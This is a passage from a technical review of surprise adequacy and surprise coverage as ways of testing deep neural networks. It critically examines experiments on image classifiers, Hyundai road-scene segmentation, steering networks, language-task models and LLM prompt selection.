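All these experiments tested the retrained network on the same kind of attack used to retrain it. In both experiments by Kim and colleagues, the test images included the 100 used for retraining, although these were only about 1% of the set for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

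The bigger problem is that the attacks were designed for the network before it was retrained. An adversarial image exploits the exact position of a class boundary, and any further training moves the boundary a little. Of the two versions of the BIM attack, BIM-A stops once the prediction has changed, so its images lie just across the boundary, unlike those of BIM-B. In 2023, retraining on 100 images raised MNIST accuracy on BIM-A from 0.87% to about 96%, but on BIM-B only to between 11% and 23%. On SVHN, accuracy reached about 48% for BIM-A and never exceeded 1.6% for BIM-B. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from small shifts in the boundary, and an attacker could undo that gain by running the attack again on the retrained network.

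Adversarial training deals with this by creating fresh attacks against the current network at every step. The standard version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point near the original image and repeats small FGSM steps, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared it with retraining on images found by coverage-guided testing. These are some of the accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

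| Network | Retraining method | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided | 98.7 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | PGD | 97.0 | 90.1 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided | 75.4 | 60.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 86.7 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| First SVHN network | Coverage-guided | 94.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| First SVHN network | PGD | 85.8 | 71.3 | 46.6 |

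Each method mainly protected the network against the kind of image used in its retraining. Coverage-guided retraining gave almost no protection against PGD, and PGD training made all three SVHN networks worse on the coverage-guided images. Both methods could also sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network lost 16 points after coverage-guided retraining and 5 after PGD training.

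This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, so it doesn't show that choosing data by surprise fails. Yan and colleagues planned to use examples from both DeepXplore and surprise adequacy, but they published one combined result for coverage-guided retraining. In their discussion, they attribute the images to DeepHunter, a program that alters an image's brightness, blur or rotation to raise neuron coverage. The names SADL-1 to SADL-3, which come from the 2018 paper's abbreviation for surprise adequacy, refer only to three SVHN classifiers. The two retraining methods also differ in how they make the images as well as how they choose them. A fair test of surprise would create one pool of PGD images, select from it by surprise, by uncertainty and at random, and then run new attacks on each retrained network.

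*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated and extended the work of Yan and colleagues, but it studies neuron coverage, so it doesn't settle the question for surprise either. A simpler experiment would be to retrain on high-surprise and low-surprise images from the same attack, matched in number and in error rate before retraining. It should also measure accuracy on ordinary images separately, given how far that fell for some of the networks that Yan and colleagues retrained.

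## Segmentation, driving and language tasks

An image classifier gives one label per image, so a tester can easily decide which activations to record, which training examples to compare them with, and whether the answer is wrong. These choices are harder for a network that labels every pixel, steers a car or answers questions in words. Researchers have made them in these ways:

| Task | What one activation trace describes | What it is compared with | What counts as an error |
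|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenting road scenes | One pixel | Training pixels of the same class | Too little overlap with the hand-labelled region |
| Steering | One video frame | All training frames | Distance from the correct angle |
| Text classification | A whole text | Training texts of the same class | The wrong class |
| Tagging names | One word | Training words with the same tag | The wrong tag |
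| Question answering | A passage and question, or the two ends of the answer | All training questions | An answer that differs from the correct one |
| Prompting a large language model | One prompt | Example prompts for the same task | An output that fails the task |

So far, surprise has worked best on tasks that amount to one or more ordinary classifications.

### Road scenes at Hyundai

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel in an image. In their 2020 study, Kim and colleagues applied surprise adequacy to a segmentation network that Hyundai was developing for self-driving cars. The images were video frames from fisheye cameras on a data-collection vehicle. Hyundai had 16,549 labelled frames for training and 2,186 for testing. The 12 classes included road, vehicles, and several kinds of lane line and road marking.

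Labelling these frames is expensive because a person has to colour in every region by hand. Hyundai's own costs were confidential, so Kim and colleagues used Google Cloud's price of 87 cents per region for each worker. A typical frame has five to ten regions. With three workers per frame and 24 frames a second, one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600. If low surprise reliably indicated a good segmentation, Hyundai could leave the least surprising frames unlabelled.

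The network takes an image of 512 by 336 pixels and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 42 positions, each with its own list of features. It computes class scores for each position, then enlarges the scores to the original image size. The output therefore has 172,032 pixels but comes from only 2,688 lists of features, one for every 64 pixels.

Kim and colleagues gave each pixel a trace by enlarging the features in the same way that the network enlarges its class scores. A pixel's activation trace is the list of enlarged features at its position. Scoring every pixel would have taken too long, so they worked with samples:

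1. They chose 10,000 training images at random and sampled 100 pixels of each class from them. This gave between 265,000 and 1 million traces per class.
2. They kept 10,000 random traces per class, and used them to estimate a density for LSA and a mean and covariance for MDSA.
3. In each new image, they sampled 1,000 pixels of each predicted class and scored them against the training traces of that class.
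4. They averaged the pixel scores to get one score per class for the image.

They also combined related classes, such as white, blue and yellow lane lines, by putting the class scores on a common scale and averaging them. An image therefore has several surprise scores, one for each class or group of classes that the network finds in it.

### Surprise and overlap

The standard measure for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted region and the hand-labelled one, divided by the number in at least one of them. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Kim and colleagues calculated one IoU per class for each image, so all the vehicles in a scene count as a single region.

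If surprise predicts poor segmentation, its rank correlation with IoU should be negative:

| Class or group | Test images | LSA and IoU | MDSA and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

These correlations are moderate to strong, except for void. Kim and colleagues had expected a noisy result there because the class covered everything outside the road, from buildings to darkness, so its pixels had no consistent features to learn. Without such features, unusual pixels are hard to tell apart from the rest.

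They concluded that MDSA can replace LSA. The two scores had rank correlations above 0.98 in every class, and MDSA processed 54,980 pixels a second, compared with 249 for LSA. An image with five classes and 1,000 sampled pixels in each would take about a tenth of a second with MDSA instead of 20 seconds with LSA. For vehicles, though, LSA predicted overlap noticeably better, despite the high rank correlation.

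The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising showed mostly empty road. This helps engineers plan data collection, because they can see what the training set lacks without labelling anything.

But part of the correlation may come from the size of the objects. If the network predicts a square region one pixel too small on every side, the IoU is 0.64 for a 10-by-10 square and 0.96 for a 100-by-100 square. Small regions also consist largely of edge pixels, whose features are probably more surprising because enlarging them blends the features of two classes. A small, distant car could then have both high surprise and low IoU even if the network had been trained on thousands like it. Comparing only images with vehicles of similar size would show how much of the correlation remains.

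All the correlations are statistically significant, and the weakest has a p-value of about 10⁻¹². But frames from the same stretch of video often show nearly the same scene, so 2,186 frames provide less independent evidence than 2,186 separate photographs would.

### Leaving half the images unlabelled

To measure the possible savings, Kim and colleagues ranked the test images by MDSA and treated the lowest-scoring ones as unlabelled. They accepted the network's segmentation of those images as correct, then used the real labels to see how often it was wrong. On the advice of Hyundai's engineers, they counted a segmentation as wrong if its IoU was below a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

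With up to half the images unlabelled, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes and road markers. With 40% unlabelled, the skipped images had an average IoU of almost 0.9 for vehicles. Kim and colleagues concluded that Hyundai could cut its labelling cost by 30% to 50% with a negligible effect on evaluation accuracy.

Whether the error is negligible depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the tester skips labelling 40% of the images and records their IoU as 1 when it is actually 0.9, the average is too high by 0.04. That wouldn't matter for a rough progress check, but it could hide a difference between two versions of a network. The tester could estimate the error by labelling a small random sample of the skipped images, then subtract it from the average.

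It is also hard to tell how much of the saving is due to surprise, because Kim and colleagues did not compare the 5% figure with the result of skipping images at random. If only 5% of all the test images had an IoU below 0.5, skipping a random half would work just as well. The share of bad segmentations did grow as they skipped more images, so the images with low surprise were segmented better than average.

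### Adding surprising images to the training data

The study also tested whether surprise can guide retraining, using images from a second data collection. Kim and colleagues trained one network on 16,750 randomly chosen images and nine more on the same images plus extra ones that contained vehicles. They took the extra images from the most surprising 30%, from the least surprising 30%, or at random. These are the resulting IoUs for vehicle bodies and for wheels, which the second dataset labelled separately:

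| Extra images | Part | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Body | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 1,675 | Body | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | Body | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | Body | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |
| None | Wheels | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 1,675 | Wheels | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.413 |
| 3,375 | Wheels | 0.413 | 0.424 | 0.416 |
| 5,025 | Wheels | 0.425 | 0.422 | 0.430 |

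High-surprise images worked best for the smallest addition, low-surprise images for the middle one and randomly chosen images for the largest. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggested that surprising images help most when a developer can add only a few, and that with more images, variety among the new ones matters more than their distance from the old ones.

A simpler explanation is chance. They trained each network only once because training was expensive. In the high-surprise column, the IoU for vehicle bodies fell from 0.433 to 0.425 when they doubled the number of extra images. More data of the same kind should not make the network worse, so a difference of 0.008 may reflect variation between training runs. High-surprise images beat randomly chosen ones by the same 0.008 in the smallest addition, and low-surprise ones by only 0.002.

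Adding images with vehicles raised the IoU by at least 0.04, however Kim and colleagues chose them. They had selected the pool of vehicle images using existing labels. A developer would not have these labels for new video, but could probably use the network's predictions to get a similar pool.

### Missed vehicles and missing baselines

Averages can hide the errors that matter most on a road. Suppose a network perfectly outlines a lorry that covers 9,900 pixels but classifies a distant car of 100 pixels as road. The IoU for vehicles is 9,900/10,000, or 0.99, so the segmentation counts as excellent even though the network missed the car.

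The surprise score is likely to miss the car too. Because the network predicts "road" for those 100 pixels, the method scores them as road. If the road region has 50,000 pixels and the tester samples 1,000 of them, only about two will come from the car. Even if those two are extremely unusual for road pixels, they will barely change the average.

The individual pixel scores are more useful here. Kim and colleagues displayed them as heatmaps beside the video, and an engineer might notice a bright spot where the car should be. They also suggested that later work use the distribution of pixel scores instead of just the mean. For example, a tester could rank images by their most surprising patch, though object edges might produce many false alarms.

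Even without this problem, the 5% of bad segmentations could be unacceptable in a safety test. Skipping half of the 972 test images with vehicles would leave up to 24 unchecked images with an IoU below 0.5. Their number matters less than whether the errors are harmless, such as a blurred outline around a parked car, or dangerous. The 14 classes in the second dataset also don't include pedestrians or cyclists.

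The largest gap is that Kim and colleagues compared LSA and MDSA only with each other, not with a confidence baseline. The network already computes softmax values for every class during segmentation, so averaging their entropy over each region would take almost no extra work. In most comparisons on image classifiers, confidence scores found errors at least as well as surprise did. The results also come from one company's network and cameras, so they don't show whether the same savings are possible elsewhere.

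### Steering angles

A steering network outputs a number, so its answers are scored by the size of their error rather than as right or wrong. Kim and colleagues tested two such networks using frames from a public self-driving challenge run by the company Udacity, 101,396 for training and 5,614 for testing. Dave-2, an Nvidia design, has nine layers and an average squared error of 0.09. Chauffeur has an average squared error of 0.10 and includes an LSTM, a component that carries information from one frame to the next.

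DSA needs classes, so only LSA and MDSA apply to the driving models. Both compare each frame with all the training frames at once. In the 2023 experiments, LSA took 68 seconds for Dave-2 and 92 seconds for Chauffeur, while MDSA took 0.08 and 0.14 seconds.

Pooling all the frames removes a check available with classifiers, where a trace can be compared only with those of the predicted class. Suppose a network steers sharply left on a straight road. The frame's trace might look ordinary among all the training traces, but it would probably stand out among traces from frames where the network steered sharply left. A tester could restore the check by dividing the angles into ranges and treating each range as a class. The boundaries would be arbitrary, though, and could separate two frames with nearly the same angle.

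Traces from a single frame may also miss problems that develop over time. For Chauffeur, Kim and colleagues recorded activations from a convolutional layer, which processes the image, rather than from the LSTM. These traces can reveal an unfamiliar scene but probably not an unfamiliar sequence of ordinary scenes.

The evidence that surprise works on these networks consists mainly of example images. In 2018, Kim and colleagues altered frames with DeepTest, a program that can shift, rotate, blur or brighten an image, and showed examples at three levels of LSA for Chauffeur. The more surprising frames were harder for a person to make out. The 2023 version added examples chosen by MDSA, along with Dave-2 frames like those in the retraining experiments. The pattern was similar, but some of the most surprising frames looked almost normal apart from a brownish tinge. Kim and colleagues suggested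 that this colour was rare in the training set.

These comparisons suggest that the scores respond to heavy distortion and unusual colours, but they don't show that the network steers worse on surprising frames. The network may follow the edge of the road well in a brownish image, and it may steer badly at a junction that a person would easily recognise. A handful of chosen examples also can't show how often the network steers well on frames with high scores.

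A more direct test would be to compute the rank correlation between surprise and squared steering error on the 5,614 unaltered test frames. The dataset already includes the correct angles, so this would require no new labeling. The tester should also check the largest errors separately, because a high correlation could come mostly from small differences that would not affect a car's safety.

### Questions about a passage

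LSA and MDSA need every trace to contain the same number of activations, but sentences vary in length and, unlike images, cannot be rescaled to a fixed size. Kim and Yoo (2020), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, tried one solution on BiDAF, a network that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. (This Kim is Seah Kim; Jinhan Kim led the studies of image classifiers and driving.) Kim and Yoo used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with 87,599 questions for training and 10,570 for testing.

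For each word in the passage, one of BiDAF's layers produces a list of numbers that combines information about the word and the question. Kim and Yoo averaged these lists over the passage to get one fixed-length trace. They acknowledged that averaging discards the order of the words and gives words in the answer no more weight than any others.

When Kim and Yoo plotted the averaged traces in two dimensions, the traces for "when", "who", "where", "how" and "why" questions formed separate groups. But the traces for correctly and incorrectly answered questions overlapped heavily.

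LSA was higher for wrong answers, with a mean of −152.8 compared with −158.4 for correct ones and a standard deviation of about 24. The p-value was about 10⁻³³, but with 10,570 questions even a small difference is statistically significant. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, LSA separates wrong answers from correct ones with an AUC of about 0.57, which is only slightly better than guessing.

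LSA and MDSA were more useful at the extreme. Kim and Yoo took the 100 most surprising questions by each score and measured the exact-match rate, which is the percentage of answers identical to the correct one. They compared it with the average of 20 random samples of 100 questions. BiDAF's layer has four sections, so they also calculated LSA for each section separately:

| Score | 100 most surprising questions | 100 random questions |
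|---|---|---|
| MDSA | 27.0% | 44.6% |
| LSA, whole layer | 31.0% | 45.4% |
| LSA, first section | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| LSA, second section | 30.0% | 46.0% |
| LSA, third section | 38.0% | 42.2% |
| LSA, fourth section | 30.0% | 45.0% |

A tester who checked 100 answers would find 73 wrong ones with MDSA, instead of about 55. Kim and Yoo concluded that all six scores can effectively select questions the network gets wrong, but that isn't true of the first section, where the difference is 0.4 points. The result for the third section is also doubtful, because a rate based on 100 questions has a margin of error of several points.

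The network answered only 52% of its training questions and 45% of its test questions correctly, so a low surprise score could mean that a question resembles training questions the network never learned to answer.

### Classifying texts and tagging names

In a larger follow-up, Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, compared three language tasks and recorded activations differently for each:

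- For text classification, they recorded one trace per text, much as for an image. The network has to combine all the words into one prediction, so the trace has a fixed length.
- For tagging names, they treated each word as a separate classification. The tags were person, location, organisation, miscellaneous and other.
- For question answering, they joined the activations for the first and last words of the answer, so the trace no longer averaged over the whole passage.

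Kim and Yoo compared surprise with entropy and with two measures based on 100 dropout runs, the variation ratio and BALD. The variation ratio is the share of runs that disagree with the network's normal prediction. BALD measures how much the disagreement between runs adds to the total uncertainty. Kim and Yoo added test inputs in order of each score and plotted how the accuracy changed. They didn't summarize the curves with a number, so the differences between scores are hard to quantify.

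On film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG News), all the surprise scores ordered the texts as expected, and accuracy fell as more surprising texts were added. Entropy also worked well, but the two dropout measures barely separated easy texts from difficult ones. Kim and Yoo wrote that surprise can outperform methods from active learning. This is fair for the dropout measures, but the curves give little reason to prefer surprise to entropy, which is much simpler. In the 2022 replication by Weiss and Tonella, the softmax scores found the model's errors on film reviews earlier than any surprise score did.

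Dropout outperformed both surprise and entropy on SST-5, where the network classified sentiment into five levels with only 44.6% accuracy. Kim and Yoo suspected that the network was undertrained or overfitted, which would make its training traces a poor reference.

LSA and MDSA did worse on tagging names. For one network's organisation tags, MDSA failed to separate easy words from difficult ones, and LSA ranked them backwards. The traces for a single tag often formed several clusters, which a single mean describes badly. The multimodal versions corrected some of these failures, such as when multimodal LSA correctly ordered one network's miscellaneous words, which plain LSA had ranked backwards.

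DSA and the variation ratio worked reliably for tagging without any such adjustment. This makes sense for DSA, because it doesn't assume that a tag has a single centre. Both take a lot of computation, but with some tags, avoiding a wrong assumption about the shape of the data may matter more than the time MDSA saves.

Question answering remained difficult. On BiDAF, accuracy did not vary with MDSA, although MDSA had been the most successful score the year before. DocQA, a related network, sometimes answered questions with high LSA better than those with low LSA. The multimodal versions reduced these problems but did not solve them.

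A weak network can't be the whole explanation, because the BiDAF version in this study answered about 67% of the questions exactly, compared with 45% in the earlier one, and MDSA still did worse. (The published table swaps the exact-match rate and the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers.) The new trace may be partly responsible, since the first and last words of an answer describe the phrase the network chose but may give little information about whether the passage contained a better one.

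Kim and Yoo compared the surprise scores for question answering only with each other, because they knew of no other way to rank the inputs. A simple alternative is to rank them by a confidence score, the product of the softmax probabilities that BiDAF gives to the first and last words of its answer.

### Large language models

Large language models pose a more basic difficulty. They are trained on far more text than a tester could process, and their developers often don't publish that text. COINSE's *Clotho is accepted to FSE 2026* (2025), a post by the research group behind a new method, adds that a model's initial training teaches it to predict the next piece of text, not to carry out the task in a particular prompt. Even a tester who had all the training data wouldn't know which part of it to compare a prompt with.

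The group's method, *Clotho* (2025), replaces the training data with a reference set of example inputs for one task, such as finding bugs in code. It takes the model's internal activations on each input, before the model writes any output, and describes their distribution with a Gaussian mixture, as multimodal LSA does. *Clotho* also uses the mixture to choose which inputs people should label next, so that the reference set stays small, and then ranks the remaining inputs.

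In tests on proprietary models, 100 inputs chosen this way contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 for a random choice. A tester can choose the inputs without paying for any answers from these models. *Clotho* also reports that its scores complement uncertainty measures taken after the model answers, so the two seem to catch partly different failures.

The scores for proprietary models came from the activations of other models, whose weights are public. This works if the same inputs are difficult for both models, and the result suggests that they often are. But it changes what the score means, because a score from another model is closer to a general estimate of the input's difficulty.

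The meaning of a score also depends on the reference set. A prompt may be unlike anything in the tester's examples even though the model saw thousands of similar texts in training. It would then get a high score because of a gap in the tester's examples. Someone testing a single task may still find it useful to know about that gap.

*At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 conference paper, uses sparse autoencoders to monitor a model while it handles unusual prompts, such as ones with typing errors or adversarial attacks. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. The approach is similar to surprise adequacy because both try to detect unfamiliar inputs from the model's activations.

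As with images, a score that responds to altered text does not necessarily respond to errors. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage on transformer language models more strictly, by adding noise to texts and comparing the alterations that caused errors with those that did no harm. The harmful ones raised coverage by only 0.32% more, so most of the increase came from the texts being new. They did not test surprise adequacy, but the same comparison would show whether surprise scores differ between harmful and harmless alterations.

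## From single scores to a coverage figure for a whole test suite

Surprise coverage reduces the scores of all the inputs in a test suite to one percentage, which is supposed to show whether the suite ranges from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

### Counting filled intervals

To compute it, a tester chooses a lower bound L and an upper bound U for the surprise score and divides the range between them into n intervals of equal width. The coverage of a suite X is then

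SC(X) = (number of intervals that contain the score of at least one input in X) / n

Scores outside the range don't count toward coverage. Kim and colleagues set the lower bound at 0 in 2018, then made it adjustable in 2023, which suits LSA because its scores can be negative.

Suppose a suite has four inputs with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1, and the lower bound is 0. With an upper bound of 2 and four intervals, each interval is 0.5 wide. The first three scores fall in the lowest interval and the last falls in the third, so coverage is 50%. Other settings give very different results for the same four inputs:

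| Upper bound | Number of intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Coverage is higher in the third row than in the first, even though the range now leaves out the most surprising input. The three low scores now fall in separate, narrower intervals, which raises coverage more than leaving out that input lowers it.

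### Suite size is part of the figure

Each input has one score and can fill at most one interval, so a suite of k inputs can cover at most k of the n intervals. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 intervals, so a suite of 100 inputs can cover at most 10% of them, and full coverage takes at least 1,000 inputs. Statement coverage has no such limit, since a single test can execute most of a program.

In practice a suite needs far more inputs than the minimum, because several inputs usually land in the same interval. If scores were spread evenly over the range, 1,000 random inputs would fill about 63% of 1,000 intervals, and 10,000 would fill almost all of them. The 10,000 MNIST test images filled only 34.1% with LSA in 2023, so their scores must be bunched in a small part of the range.

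The figure also doesn't depend on how many inputs share an interval. A tester could keep one MNIST image for each of the 341 filled intervals, delete the other 9,659, and report the same coverage. The formula doesn't separate the classes either, so a suite in which the network classifies every image as a cat could in principle match the coverage of one with all ten classes.

### Bounds, layers and intervals chosen by hand

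As well as the bounds, Kim and colleagues chose the layer and the number of intervals by hand. These are the results for the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set:

| Study and score | Activation layer | Range of scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, LSA | Third | 0 to 100 | 46.2% |
| 2018, DSA | Third | 0 to 2 | 66.2% |
| 2023, LSA | Sixth | −200 to 400 | 34.3% |
| 2023, DSA | Sixth | 0 to 2.5 | 64.8% |
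| 2023, MDSA | Sixth | 0 to 2,000 | 31.1% |

The network's accuracy differed slightly between the two studies, so the settings may not explain the whole change from 46.2% to 34.3%. But the last three rows come from the same network, layer and 10,000 images. If a tester required 50% coverage, this test set would pass under DSA but fail under LSA and MDSA.

The settings for Chauffeur, the steering network, are stranger. In 2018 the upper bound for LSA was 5, and the published formula starts at 0. In 2023 the range was −70 to 0. No score can fall in both ranges, yet the two studies describe the same pre-trained network, layer and test frames, and their coverage figures are similar, at 48.9% in 2018 and 47.2% in 2023. The 2018 calculation may have used a lower bound that isn't in the published formula. If it didn't, the two coverage figures are based on entirely different scores.

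Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found no published guidance on choosing the bounds for other networks. They asked the creators of surprise coverage, who suggested using the smallest and largest scores among all the test inputs. This rule is clear, but it lets one extreme input set the width of every interval. If one DSA score is 20 and the rest are below 2, the rest all fall in the lowest tenth of the range, and coverage can't rise much above 10%.

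### Intervals that no useful input can fill

A program has a fixed number of statements, but there is no limit to how surprising an input can be, so measuring coverage requires an upper bound. Kim and colleagues compared this to path coverage, where a loop can give a program infinitely many paths and the tester has to set a limit. They intended the bound to exclude inputs that are irrelevant to the task.

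If the upper bound is too high, only irrelevant inputs can reach the top intervals, so a tester can raise coverage by adding pictures of static. A bound that is too low excludes unusual inputs that the network may encounter in use. A tester can't choose the right bound from the scores alone, because relevance depends on how people will use the network. An upper bound also doesn't exclude irrelevant inputs with low scores, such as single-colour images that barely activate a network.

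For CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues set the LSA range at −5 to 3,200. The 10,000 test images covered 15.9% of the 1,000 intervals. Adding 4,000 adversarial images raised coverage to only 22.2%, which left 778 intervals empty. A tester can't tell from this figure whether the suite lacks important inputs or whether no sensible photograph would score high enough to fill the empty intervals. Testers of ordinary software have a similar problem with code that no input can reach, but they can read the code and work out why.

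### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues wanted surprise coverage to rise as a suite became more varied, and to agree with existing coverage criteria. If it didn't agree, they reasoned, it might be measuring something other than variety. They started with the ordinary test set and added 1,000 adversarial images at a time, each batch from a different attack. These are the percentages for MNIST in 2023:

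| Criterion | Test set | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA coverage | 34.1 | 37.5 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DSA coverage | 46.0 | 61.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| MDSA coverage | 53.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 | 73.1 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| K-multisection | 70.6 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Neuron boundary | 8.3 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 48.5 |
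| Strong activation | 13.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Plain neuron coverage | 66.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 69.9 |

The 2018 results were similar, with LSA coverage rising from 29.5% to 62.0%. Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria, except for plain neuron coverage, which often hardly changed.

This is weak support because surprise coverage, like the neuron-based counts, can never fall when a tester adds inputs, so the two will tend to rise together. The threshold for counting an increase was also low. Kim and colleagues noted that coverage rose by more than 0.1 percentage points in 147 of 169 steps, but 0.1 points is one newly filled interval out of 1,000.

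The experiment also had no control that added only the same number of ordinary images. Chen, Yan and colleagues ran such a control for k-multisection coverage. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave a coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images made with the C&W attack raised it to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

They didn't repeat this control for surprise coverage, but the published figures allow a rough check. When images arrive in random order, each new batch tends to fill fewer new intervals than the one before. The 10,000 MNIST test images filled 341 intervals with LSA, an average of 34 per thousand images, so another 1,000 ordinary images should add at most about 3.4 points. The FGSM, BIM-A and C&W batches stayed within that limit, adding 3.4, 3.2 and 0.4 points, but BIM-B added 16.5 and JSMA 13.4. Suite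 size alone can't explain those last two increases, so surprise coverage depends on what the new images are like, at least for some attacks.

### Suites of equal size

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues held the number of inputs constant and built suites by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. For each attack and each of nine combinations of dataset and network, they made 500 suites of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). They then measured the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. They computed surprise coverage from the last hidden layer, using 1,000 intervals and the bounds that its creators had suggested.

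These are the correlations for suites of 1,000 inputs, from the lowest to the highest across the attacks. Strong activation coverage did best among the five neuron-based criteria:

| Dataset and network | LSA coverage | DSA coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | −0.01 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.26 | −0.18 to 0.16 |
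| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.40 to −0.21 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.74 to −0.69 | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.20 to −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Driving, Dave-2 | 0.96 to 0.99 | – | −0.65 to 0.53 |
| Driving, Chauffeur | 0.71 to 0.99 | – | 0.16 to 0.81 |
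| Spoken words, DeepSpeech | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

LSA coverage had a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine combinations. Chen and colleagues concluded that comparing a network's behaviour with its training data is more promising than counting neurons. In 2023, Kim and colleagues cited the study as showing that surprise coverage correlates with the share of adversarial inputs. LSA coverage did so on the simpler tasks, but it had little or no positive correlation on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and DSA coverage on CIFAR-100 fell sharply as the share of adversarial images rose.

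Chen and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ordinary and adversarial images had similar surprise scores, so no way of combining the scores could have separated them. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, many adversarial images scored higher, but their scores were so close together that they filled only a few intervals. Ranking by raw score would have worked in that case, but converting the scores to coverage lost that information.

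The upper bound mattered even more. For the four smaller image classifiers, Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs. LSA's correlation on MNIST fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it fell from at least 0.54 to −0.83 or below. They call this a slight change, but it probably excluded mostly adversarial inputs. If so, suites with more adversarial images had fewer inputs left to fill intervals, which would lower the correlation almost automatically. Still, the creators of surprise coverage intended the upper bound to exclude extreme inputs, and doing so in this test reversed the result.

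Using the share of adversarial inputs as the target also causes a problem. Suppose ordinary images fill one half of the range and adversarial images fill the other half. A suite with equal numbers of both then has the highest coverage, and a suite of only adversarial images covers no more of the range than one of only ordinary images. The correlation between coverage and the adversarial share would be about zero, even though the most varied suite had the highest coverage. A low correlation in this study therefore doesn't prove that surprise coverage fails to measure variety.

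The results for real mistakes are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs alone and compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. The correlations were between −0.21 and 0.12 for LSA and between −0.05 and 0.15 for DSA. They attributed this to the small number of errors among ordinary inputs. That could explain the results for MNIST, where the network got 1.3% wrong, but not for ImageNet, where VGG-19 got 35% wrong. A better explanation is that large random suites have similar error rates. A random suite of 1,000 images would contain about 353 of VGG-19's errors, usually give or take 15, so there is very little variation in error rate for coverage to track.

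### The same dispute in ordinary software

Researchers who study ordinary programs have argued for years about whether to hold suite size constant. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) reviews the dispute. One side includes a 2014 experiment by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five Java projects. Statement coverage correlated moderately to strongly with the detection of artificial faults, but only negligibly to moderately among suites of the same size. In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues studied 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation, which did not improve when they also took suite size into account.

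The 2020 review argues that fixing the size and drawing tests at random is the wrong way to resolve this. It makes three main objections:

- Developers don't decide to write 300 tests and then pick them at random. They write tests to exercise a feature or to reach uncovered code.
- Size and coverage are so closely linked that holding one constant removes most of the variation in the other. The remaining correlation is bound to be weaker.
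- If nearly every suite finds the fault, or nearly none does, the correlation can't be high. With a normally distributed coverage figure, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 90% do.

One fault in the review illustrates the third objection. Of 6,068 available tests, 23 reveal the fault, so a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one. The correlation then can't exceed 0.56, however good the criterion is. The review recommends statistical models that include both size and coverage. It also compares suites built to satisfy a criterion with randomly chosen ones.

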